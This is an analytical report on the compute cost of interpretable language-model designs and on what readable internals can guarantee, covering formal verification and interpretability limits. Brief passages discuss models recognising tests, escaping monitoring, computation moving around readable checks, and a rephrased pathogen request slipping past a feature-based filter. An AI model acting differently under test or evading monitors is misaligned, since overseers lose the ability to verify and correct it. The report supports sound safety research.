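A 5 per cent higher loss sounds minor, but loss falls so slowly that making up the difference can take a lot of compute. For ordinary next-token models, Madsen and colleagues found that the best achievable loss falls roughly as

L = a · C^−0.06

where C is training compute. If an interpretable model has *r* times the loss of an ordinary one at the same compute, and its own loss falls at the same rate, it needs r^(1/0.06) times as much compute to catch up. A loss 3 per cent higher therefore equals about 1.6 times the compute, and 5 per cent equals about 2.3 times.

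PRISM has the best data for this, because its developers trained ordinary models of the same sizes on the same 10 billion tokens. Taking the logarithm of each perplexity gives the loss, and the formula does the rest:

| Training text | Weights | Extra loss | Equivalent extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124M | 3.1% | 1.7 times |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350M | 4.4% | 2.0 times |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760M | 4.6% | 2.1 times |
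| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6B | 1.7% | 1.3 times |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6B | 5.3% | 2.3 times |

The first three rows suggest that larger models give up more capability. The fourth row does not fit this trend, but it comes from a later run with better settings, so the trend remains uncertain.

The last row provides a rough check on the formula. PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match what the ordinary model achieved with 10 billion, which is about five times the compute and twice what the formula predicts. The difference may arise because the formula assumes that developers enlarge the model and the training text together, whereas here only the text grew. A fair estimate is therefore that PRISM needs two to five times the compute to match an ordinary model.

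The formula also assumes a pure power law, in which loss keeps falling towards zero. Real text is partly unpredictable, so loss must level off somewhere above zero. Madsen and colleagues put this floor at 1.86 for ordinary next-token models. If that is right, and the curve with a floor has the same slope as the power law at a loss of 2.5, then closing a 3 per cent gap at that loss takes 1.6 times the compute under either formula. But when the ordinary model's loss is 2.0, closing a 3 per cent gap takes about 4.6 times the compute under the formula with a floor, because so little of the remaining loss is avoidable. A percentage gap measured on small models may therefore understate the extra compute needed at the frontier, unless the gap shrinks as models grow.

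### Overheads, multiples and growing penalties

How far an interpretable design would fall behind at the frontier depends on how its disadvantage changes with model size. The disadvantage could be a fixed overhead that matters less in larger models, a need for a constant multiple of the compute, or a penalty that keeps growing.

Steerling's concept layer adds a mostly fixed number of weights. Each labelled concept needs one list of 4,096 weights to detect it and another to represent it. The 33,732 labelled concepts therefore need 276 million weights, and the unlabelled concepts add about 28 million, together roughly 4 per cent of the model. Madsen and colleagues calculate that this share would fall below 1 per cent at frontier scale, because the rest of the network grows much faster than the layer.

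This holds only if the list of concepts stays the same length. Guide Labs wants to reach millions of concepts, and a frontier model that does research or writes software would presumably need many more than Steerling has. A million labelled concepts in the present format would take 8.2 billion weights, more than Steerling has in total. Guide Labs already compresses its unlabelled concepts, and the same method would cut that to about a quarter of a billion. But it would fit a million concepts into 256 dimensions, where they would overlap heavily.

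A constant multiple puts a developer behind its rivals by a fixed amount of time. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that the same result takes a sixth of the compute a year later. At that rate, a design that needs 2.3 times the compute is between five and six months behind. For weight-sparse models the delay is

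log(100) ÷ log(6) ≈ 2.6 years, to log(1,000) ÷ log(6) ≈ 3.9 years

This is less hopeless than "1,000 times" sounds, but only if the gains carry over to sparse models. Better training text should help a sparse model too, but a faster way to multiply dense blocks of numbers would not. Even after four years, the sparse model wouldn't have caught up with dense models, because they would have improved too.

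If an interpretable model's loss falls more slowly with compute than an ordinary model's, its compute penalty grows with scale. Suppose two designs start with equal loss at the same compute, and loss then scales as compute to the power −0.060 for the ordinary design and −0.055 for the interpretable one. After a thousandfold increase in the ordinary model's compute, the interpretable model needs 1.9 times as much compute to match it. After a millionfold increase, it needs 3.5 times as much. Such a small difference in exponents would be hard to detect in small experiments.

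The extra compute that weight sparsity requires may grow with model size, because Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had trouble keeping their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimated from small models that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability. If the penalty does grow, that estimate is too low for large models.

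For Steerling, the evidence can't rule out a growing penalty, because the shrinking overhead in the paired experiments could have hidden one.

The full training run also had a problem that Madsen and colleagues say they had not seen at small scale. In the last third of the run, the labelled and unlabelled concepts began to carry overlapping information, and the measure of that overlap, which had been low, rose to about 2.7. They blame the combination of heavy masking and less help from the true labels. A further 150 billion tokens of training brought the measure down to 1.55, but it rose to 2.86 when the model was trained to follow instructions. A developer spending a thousand times as much would want to know about such a problem before starting.

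They also found that, with a fixed compute budget, no single model size is best for every aspect of readability. A larger model trained on less text detects concepts more accurately and separates the two kinds of concept better, while a smaller model trained on more text has concept embeddings that match their names better. The size that gives the lowest loss is a compromise between the two.

The paired comparisons also don't measure whether Steerling loses capability by using masked diffusion, because each pair compares diffusion with diffusion or next-token with next-token. Guide Labs chose diffusion partly because it makes removing a word a fair test, so if diffusion is the weaker way to train a language model, the lost capability is part of what Steerling gives up for interpretability. A developer could put the concept layer on a next-token model instead, but that model would not have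 learned to treat a blank token as missing information. The compute formula also leaves out the work of labelling 1.5 trillion tokens, although this should matter less as models grow, because it depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model.

### The distance to frontier compute

Steerling took 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs to train. Outsiders had to guess the training compute of frontier models until late 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to Radar Digital's news report on Kaplan's post, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN points out on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

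A model at that limit would take about 1,300 times as much compute as Steerling, or roughly 80 years on the 320 processors that Guide Labs used for its main run. The word "most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, says the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guesses that the company's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷.

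If PRISM still needed two to five times the compute at frontier scale, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOPs would take 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, less than Nesov's guess for a single training run by a frontier developer. A weight-sparse equivalent would take 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOPs, or about 7 to 67 times his guess.

Compute accounts for only part of the gap to the frontier. Kaplan attributes the low compute totals to rapid progress in algorithms, and argues that compute alone has become a poor guide to a model's capabilities. Developers keep many of those algorithms secret, so a small company with 10²⁶ FLOPs would still get a weaker model than Anthropic does, whether or not it built the model to be interpretable.

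backslashN sees the low figure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because more groups could train dangerous models without anyone noticing. By the same reasoning, it is good news for anyone who wants to build an interpretable model near the frontier, provided they can learn or rediscover the methods.

### Why the forecasts differ

Madsen and colleagues believe that a "frontier-grade interpretable model is feasible", including agents whose every action people could break down and inspect. Their reasons are that the concept layer's cost did not grow in their experiments, that its share of the weights will shrink, and that small models predicted Steerling's loss fairly well. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because that prediction reached about 250 times beyond the largest small model, and getting from Steerling to 10²⁶ would mean extrapolating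 by another factor of 1,300.

Their forecast is plausible if "interpretable" means, as it does for Steerling, a readable final sum on top of an unreadable transformer. No measurements so far suggest that adding such a layer would give up too much capability. Their promise about agents is much bolder. A concept layer could show that the concept "file deletion" raised a command's score, but the reasons for that choice would still lie in the transformer below.

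OpenAI's Gao and colleagues say that their weight-sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". This hardly conflicts with the optimistic forecast for Steerling, because weight sparsity is meant to expose the computation that Steerling leaves hidden.

Even the OpenAI team's more modest aim, a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, would take a lot of compute. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs by the usual rule. At 100 to 1,000 times that, a sparse version would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, which is in the range used to train today's frontier models. Training methods have improved a lot since 2020, so the real figure should be lower.

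A third option is to build small readable models of particular behaviours instead of making the whole frontier model readable. The OpenAI team suggested this for its bridges, with deception and refusal as examples. This would take much less compute. If an ordinary model needed 10²² FLOPs to reproduce one behaviour of a frontier model, a sparse one would need 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, or 1 to 10 per cent of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run. Training a bridge also requires running the frontier model throughout, which adds to the compute needed.

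Building a small interpretable model of one behaviour depends on whether that behaviour can be separated from everything else the large model has learned. Closing a quotation mark is a narrow task, but deceiving someone requires a model to represent what that person believes, what is true and the goal of the deception. A small model of deception might therefore have to contain much of the large one. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind saw no sign that interpretable designs would become cheap enough for frontier models.

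### Reinforcement learning and agents

All the conversions above use loss, which measures little of the effect of the training stage that now matters most. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss measures how well the raw model predicts text, before reinforcement learning trains it to solve problems or write code. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 12 points lower, though differences in how evaluators ran the tests make the scores hard to compare exactly.

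Reinforcement learning also coincides with faster progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a general index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over a recent two-year period as over the two years before. Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

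The readable designs have had almost none of this kind of training. Steerling's training stops after the model learns to imitate good answers to instructions, and even that stage gave mixed results. On the four tests that Guide Labs' comparisons include both before and after that stage, Steerling's average rose by 0.9 points, the smallest gain of the six models with both results. OLMo 2 gained 2.7 points, LLaDA 11.4 and LLaMA3 18.9.

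Part of this difference is an artefact. LLaDA's score on one science test jumped from 45.9 to 88.5 per cent, probably because evaluators changed how they gave or marked the questions. Steerling had also already gained a lot from extra mathematics in the previous stage. Still, these numbers are not evidence that a concept layer leaves later training unaffected, and nobody has trained a matching model without the layer to test this.

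Reinforcement learning would raise a problem that Steerling has so far avoided, because the model would write its own training text, and Atlas labels exist only for documents that Guide Labs processed in advance. The company would have to label each new batch as the model produced it, or stop training the concepts on labels. Without labels, the reward would push the concept variables towards whatever helps the model succeed, and the variable for "football" could gradually come to represent something else.

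Madsen and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for the concepts it uses as well as for its answers. For example, a medical model could get a higher reward for relying on symptoms than on the patient's postcode. But this adds training pressure to the same variables that people read, and the bird networks showed that a network can easily satisfy a requirement on its concepts while passing the information another way.

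Weight-sparse models would face a more basic obstacle: they are inefficient to run as well as to train, and reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt each problem many times. Long tasks are also a problem for designs that replace attention. The Prototype Transformer got worse when its developers doubled its context to 2,048 tokens, and an agent working on a software project may have to read hundreds of times as much.

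### Who would accept the cost

A company that makes its model interpretable bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to users, regulators and people who never use the product. The company also risks falling behind if rivals build ordinary models. Competition therefore favours interpretable designs only when the company's own benefit covers the cost, as it did when models were made to write out their reasoning.

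Written reasoning may also show what happens when that changes. If looped models need 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, a developer that avoids looping uses 2 to 10 times as much. OpenAI reportedly used looping in part of Astra, and may have given up some efficiency by not using it more.

Companies have accepted small delays for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a six-week delay is equivalent to needing about 1.2 times the compute. A concept layer that really needed only a few per cent more compute would therefore set a company back less than the delay Anthropic has already accepted. PRISM's two to five times the compute would correspond to a delay of five to eleven months, and weight sparsity to a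 delay of years.

Agreements between companies could change the incentives, depending on their wording. In November 2026, as Kaplan recounts, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Such a rule would reward a company whose models are easier to understand, because it could cross the limit sooner.

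A limit on loss would also disadvantage readable designs less than a limit on compute would. Suppose a design needs 2.3 times the usual compute. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOPs, it could only match an ordinary model trained with 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, so its developer would have to sell a weaker product. Under a cap on loss, both models could reach the same loss, though the readable one would cost more to train.

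Kaplan objects to relying on loss alone because developers could respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks for alignment. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic proposes looking instead at a combination of the finished model's abilities, its capacity to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building the next system. Independent evaluators with access to the companies' internal processes would take part. A readable model would have an advantage under this scheme only if its readability made it harder for the model to escape monitoring.

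A loss of capability is easier to justify away from the frontier. A hospital or bank that has to give reasons for its decisions may prefer a model that scores a few points below the strongest available if its explanations are reliable. Such customers could support a company like Guide Labs for years without giving Anthropic or OpenAI any reason to change how they build their largest models.

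## What readable internals would and would not guarantee

A hospital that finds a fault in its model can correct it and carry on. Some researchers expect no second chance with a very capable AI system, so they want strong evidence that it is safe before anyone runs it. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He doesn't call the problem impossible for people with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects them to face the first dangerous system with early, inferior safety methods. He compares these methods to the sigmoid, a function most neural networks used for decades before researchers adopted the ReLU, which works much better.

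Critics can reply that developers get many tries before the dangerous one, because they can test each model, correct its faults and apply what they learn to the next, slightly stronger model. Noosphere89 (2024), in *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*, disputes the claim that alignment has to work on a first critical try. Testing and correction could well be enough if dangerous abilities arrive gradually and models behave the same way in tests as in use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had learned to recognise tests, which is a reason to doubt the second condition.

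Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use a self-driving car as an example of what testing can establish. If the car covers a million miles without trouble, they say, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of covering a million without a failure. Being 95 per cent sure would take about three million failure-free miles. The estimate also no longer holds if conditions change, such as when other drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars.

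### A specification, a world model and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want a quantitative guarantee for safety-critical systems, which they say needs three components. A *specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *world model* describes what the system's outputs would cause. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

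One of their examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the verifier checks that the risk from each accepted sequence is below a set limit.

A proof that a system meets its specification is only as reliable as the world model it uses. If the world model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each of *n* steps, a system that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90 per cent.

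A verifier can check each output before it takes effect without anyone understanding the AI system, and people need to trust only the code that checks the proof, which can be a few hundred lines long. Readable internals would still help the verifier, because modular and interpretable systems are easier to analyse with formal tools. They could also make some specifications possible. For example, verifying that a chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful requires a reliable way to read its beliefs. But readable internals would help little with the world model, because a perfect account of how a network approved a DNA sequence would not show whether the sequence causes disease.

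Dalrymple and colleagues also consider doing without a separate world model. Researchers would extract a readable *policy*, the rule by which the system chooses its actions, and prove that the policy is safe. This could be harder, because a good policy can be much more complex than a model of the world it acts in. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than any policy that plays chess well.

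### Proofs about tiny transformers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, came closer than most to a proof based on reading a network. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layer, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were right 99.92 per cent of the time.

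In these models, each step up in a number's size multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so in the list 17, 52, 8, 30 almost all the attention goes to 52. The model then copies the number it attends to into the output.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but understanding the model allows shorter proofs. Attention takes a weighted average, so the output for 17, 52, 8, 30 is roughly a blend of the outputs for simpler lists such as 17, 52, 17, 30 and 8, 52, 8, 30. If the model is right on all the simpler lists, it must be right on the original, so the proof only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers. An even shorter proof uses the attention pattern to treat all sufficiently small numbers alike. This proof assumes the values that would hurt accuracy most for whatever the interpretation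 leaves out.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 3 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers alike | 2 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding errors | 2 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

Checking only the simpler lists takes about four million times less computation than running them all, but the resulting guarantee is loose, allowing for about 790,000 wrong answers when the real number is about 13,000. It also covers only the average and doesn't identify which lists fail, so it isn't enough if one of them is dangerous.

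The worst-case assumption is the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an error of 1 or −1 at random. The total is typically about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs must allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and then multiplied them, the provable limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

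The proofs also provide a strict test of whether an interpretation is faithful to the model. More faithful interpretations tended to give higher guaranteed accuracy, even for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to judge mechanistic explanations from any source. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the method to compare competing explanations of networks that learn to combine symmetries, and its new explanation gave tighter guarantees with shorter proofs.

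*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addressed feed-forward layers, which Gross and colleagues had left out. Earlier researchers had described one such layer by listing what it does with every input, but that list was no shorter than the layer itself. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), these accuracy proofs and related proofs that a circuit agrees with its model still work only on small models.

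The Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross and colleagues' project, is pursuing estimates that don't assume the worst case. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate from a model's internals how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is low enough. The estimate has to compete with running the model on many random inputs. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Center's estimates beat random sampling on wide networks whose weights were still random. On a trained network with 432 weights, merely matching random sampling would be a major breakthrough, according to the Center's *AlgZoo*. The largest *AlgZoo* network that the team more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

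### Turning networks into programs

In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues replaced neural networks with Python code. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward. Their program then sorted the hidden states into clusters, matched each cluster to bits or whole numbers, and searched for the simplest formulas that linked them. The resulting code solved 32 of the 62 tasks with 100 per cent accuracy.

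When a network had learned to add binary numbers, its hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. The extracted program adds one column at a time:

```
output bit = carry XOR first bit XOR second bit
new carry  = 1 if carry + first bit + second bit > 1, else 0
```

Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a language for verifying code, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including numbers never tested. Addition is an ideal case because it has an exact specification and needs no world model. The proof applies only to the program, and the original network could still make mistakes on longer numbers. A cautious user would therefore run the program instead of the network.

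The method failed when hidden states were too noisy to sort or when a network stored information in continuous values. Even correct code could be hard to follow. One program that added the last five numbers included the step b − c − d − e + x + 480. Further simplification reduced it to a program that remembers five numbers and adds them.

Transformer Programs, a design from 2023, restrict a transformer so that people can convert the trained network directly into Python. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, examined one that counts how often each value occurs in a list. It was right on every test example, but a verifier found that it answered "six" for a list of seven 4s. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly but didn't have "seven" among its possible answers, because no training example had required it.

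A separate model with the same settings failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible lists of up to seven values. A random sample of 1,000 of those lists would have missed the fault almost nine times in ten. After the researchers added training examples with larger counts, five retrained models were right on every possible list.

Reading the code helped less when the task was to rank values by how often they occur. Lee and colleagues traced one wrong answer to a correct count that had too much influence on the final scores, but they couldn't recover the program's overall method. After they enlarged the model and changed its training data, it got the same list wrong in a different way.

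### Where the computation goes

Training can bypass a readable component. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) replaced attention heads in a network of about 8,000 weights with short programs, then retrained the network to repair the damage. The retrained network could do its tasks again, but training had created a route around the programs, so it no longer needed them. When Somani changed the training to make each program matter, part of the work moved to another attention head.

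In a larger network, the same size as the smallest GPT-2, Somani prevented new bypasses by freezing every weight outside the programs. This made it possible to verify a circuit that chose the correct closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. The proof covers only those prompts and the modified network.

Computation ended up outside the readable parts in most of the other designs too. Training rewards accurate output whatever path the information takes. If the labelled variables can't carry all the useful information and another path can, the network tends to learn to use that path.

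| Design | What people can read | Where other computation goes | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Named concepts | Extra information in the concept values, or a side channel | Leakage tests and the completeness score |
| Steerling-8B | Labelled concepts | Unlabelled concepts, the residual and the transformer | The residual's share only |
| PRISM | Prototypes | The residual and the transformer | Loss after removing the residual |
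| Backpack | Word senses | The transformer that weights them | No measure |
| SoLU | Strongly active neurons | Weak activations that LayerNorm restores | Sorting examples by hand |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Circuits for chosen tasks | Nodes and connections outside the circuit | Ablation and counts of unused connections |
| Transformer Program | Python code | Mixtures of choices during training | Accuracy before and after extraction |
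| Written reasoning | The text | Hidden states | Hints, altered steps and opaque serial depth |

A program extracted from a network can be much less accurate than the network itself. Midway through training, when each choice was still a mixture of options, one of Lee and colleagues' addition models got 90.5 per cent of answers right, while the program extracted from it got 14.2 per cent right. People can also hide computation by accident when they tidy up a circuit. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI merged units that looked redundant in their bracket circuit, and warned that doing so can conceal superposition.

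The evidence that training moved computation out of the readable part is strongest for Somani's programs and the concept bottlenecks, where researchers could compare that part with what it was supposed to do. In Steerling and the Backpack, the transformer was unreadable from the start, so adding the labelled layer may not have moved any computation into it. Rule lists avoid the problem because they have no unreadable part for computation to move into, so a CORELS list that lacks a useful fact makes less accurate predictions.

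### Labels that fail on new text

Even if a model uses a variable, the variable's label may be right only for familiar inputs. Ladner and Althoff tested this in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) on sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five families of models. In one example, the strongest features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen matched its meaning. After a small change in wording, the strongest features described workplace culture, and a safety filter that relied on them would have let the request through.

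For GPT-2's autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym left about 11 of the 20 strongest features in place, on average across layers, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about 5. Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder was more stable, keeping about 18 after a synonym replacement and 14 after a rephrasing. Some of these changes may reflect real changes in the model, because replacing one word also changed GPT-2's prediction 21 per cent of the time.

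Ladner and Althoff then used a formal verifier to calculate an upper bound on how far an autoencoder's output could differ from the real hidden state when someone swaps in synonyms. They reduced this bound by about 90 per cent by retraining the autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features could be proven to remain after the swaps. These are post-hoc tools, but a built-in concept layer runs a similar risk because it also learns its labels from a limited sample of text.

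### Too many readable parts

Steerling attributes each token to up to 160 concepts, so an answer of 1,000 tokens could involve 160,000 contributions. Someone could check any one of them and still not know why the model gave that answer.

Simple tasks can also require large circuits. Somani's circuit for quotation marks had three connections. An exact circuit for choosing between square and curly brackets needed all 144 attention heads, although the two tasks call for the same method with different symbols. Lee and colleagues found that even programs they wrote by hand could need many layers or large lookup tables.

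A computer can check a proof that is too long for people to read, so size alone doesn't rule out a guarantee. But the computer needs an exact statement of what to prove.

### No agreed label for deception

That statement is easy to write for brackets but very hard to write for the behaviour that worries safety researchers most. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people disagree about what counts as harm, and that a rule against lying raises similar problems. Developers could use a substitute that is easier to measure, but a capable system may satisfy it while causing harm.

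Concept labels don't solve this, because most Atlas labels describe what a text is about, and deception is something a writer does. A concept variable trained on topic labels would probably respond to a detective novel about deception and miss a fraudulent set of accounts that never mentions it. To label the accounts correctly, someone would have to know what the writer believed and intended. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and a low reading on a variable named "deception" could easily create such false confidence.

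### Checks that opaque models do not allow

Defenders of readable designs can argue that a partial view is still useful. Lee and colleagues used the counting program's code to work out which training examples to add, and OpenAI used its bracket circuit to predict a mistake on new text. An auditor who finds that a loan model uses a forbidden variable can reject the model without understanding the rest of it. Approving a model from a partial view is much harder, because the same information may reach the output by another route.

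Dalrymple and colleagues also favour several layers of protection and think partial successes are worth having. If two independent checks each miss 1 dangerous output in 100, together they miss 1 in 10,000. A check on a model's internals is useful alongside a test of its behaviour because the two can fail for different reasons. But if training has taught the model to behave well in tests and has also moved the relevant computation out of the labelled variables, both checks may miss the same dangerous output. The combined failure rate could then be close to 1 in 100.
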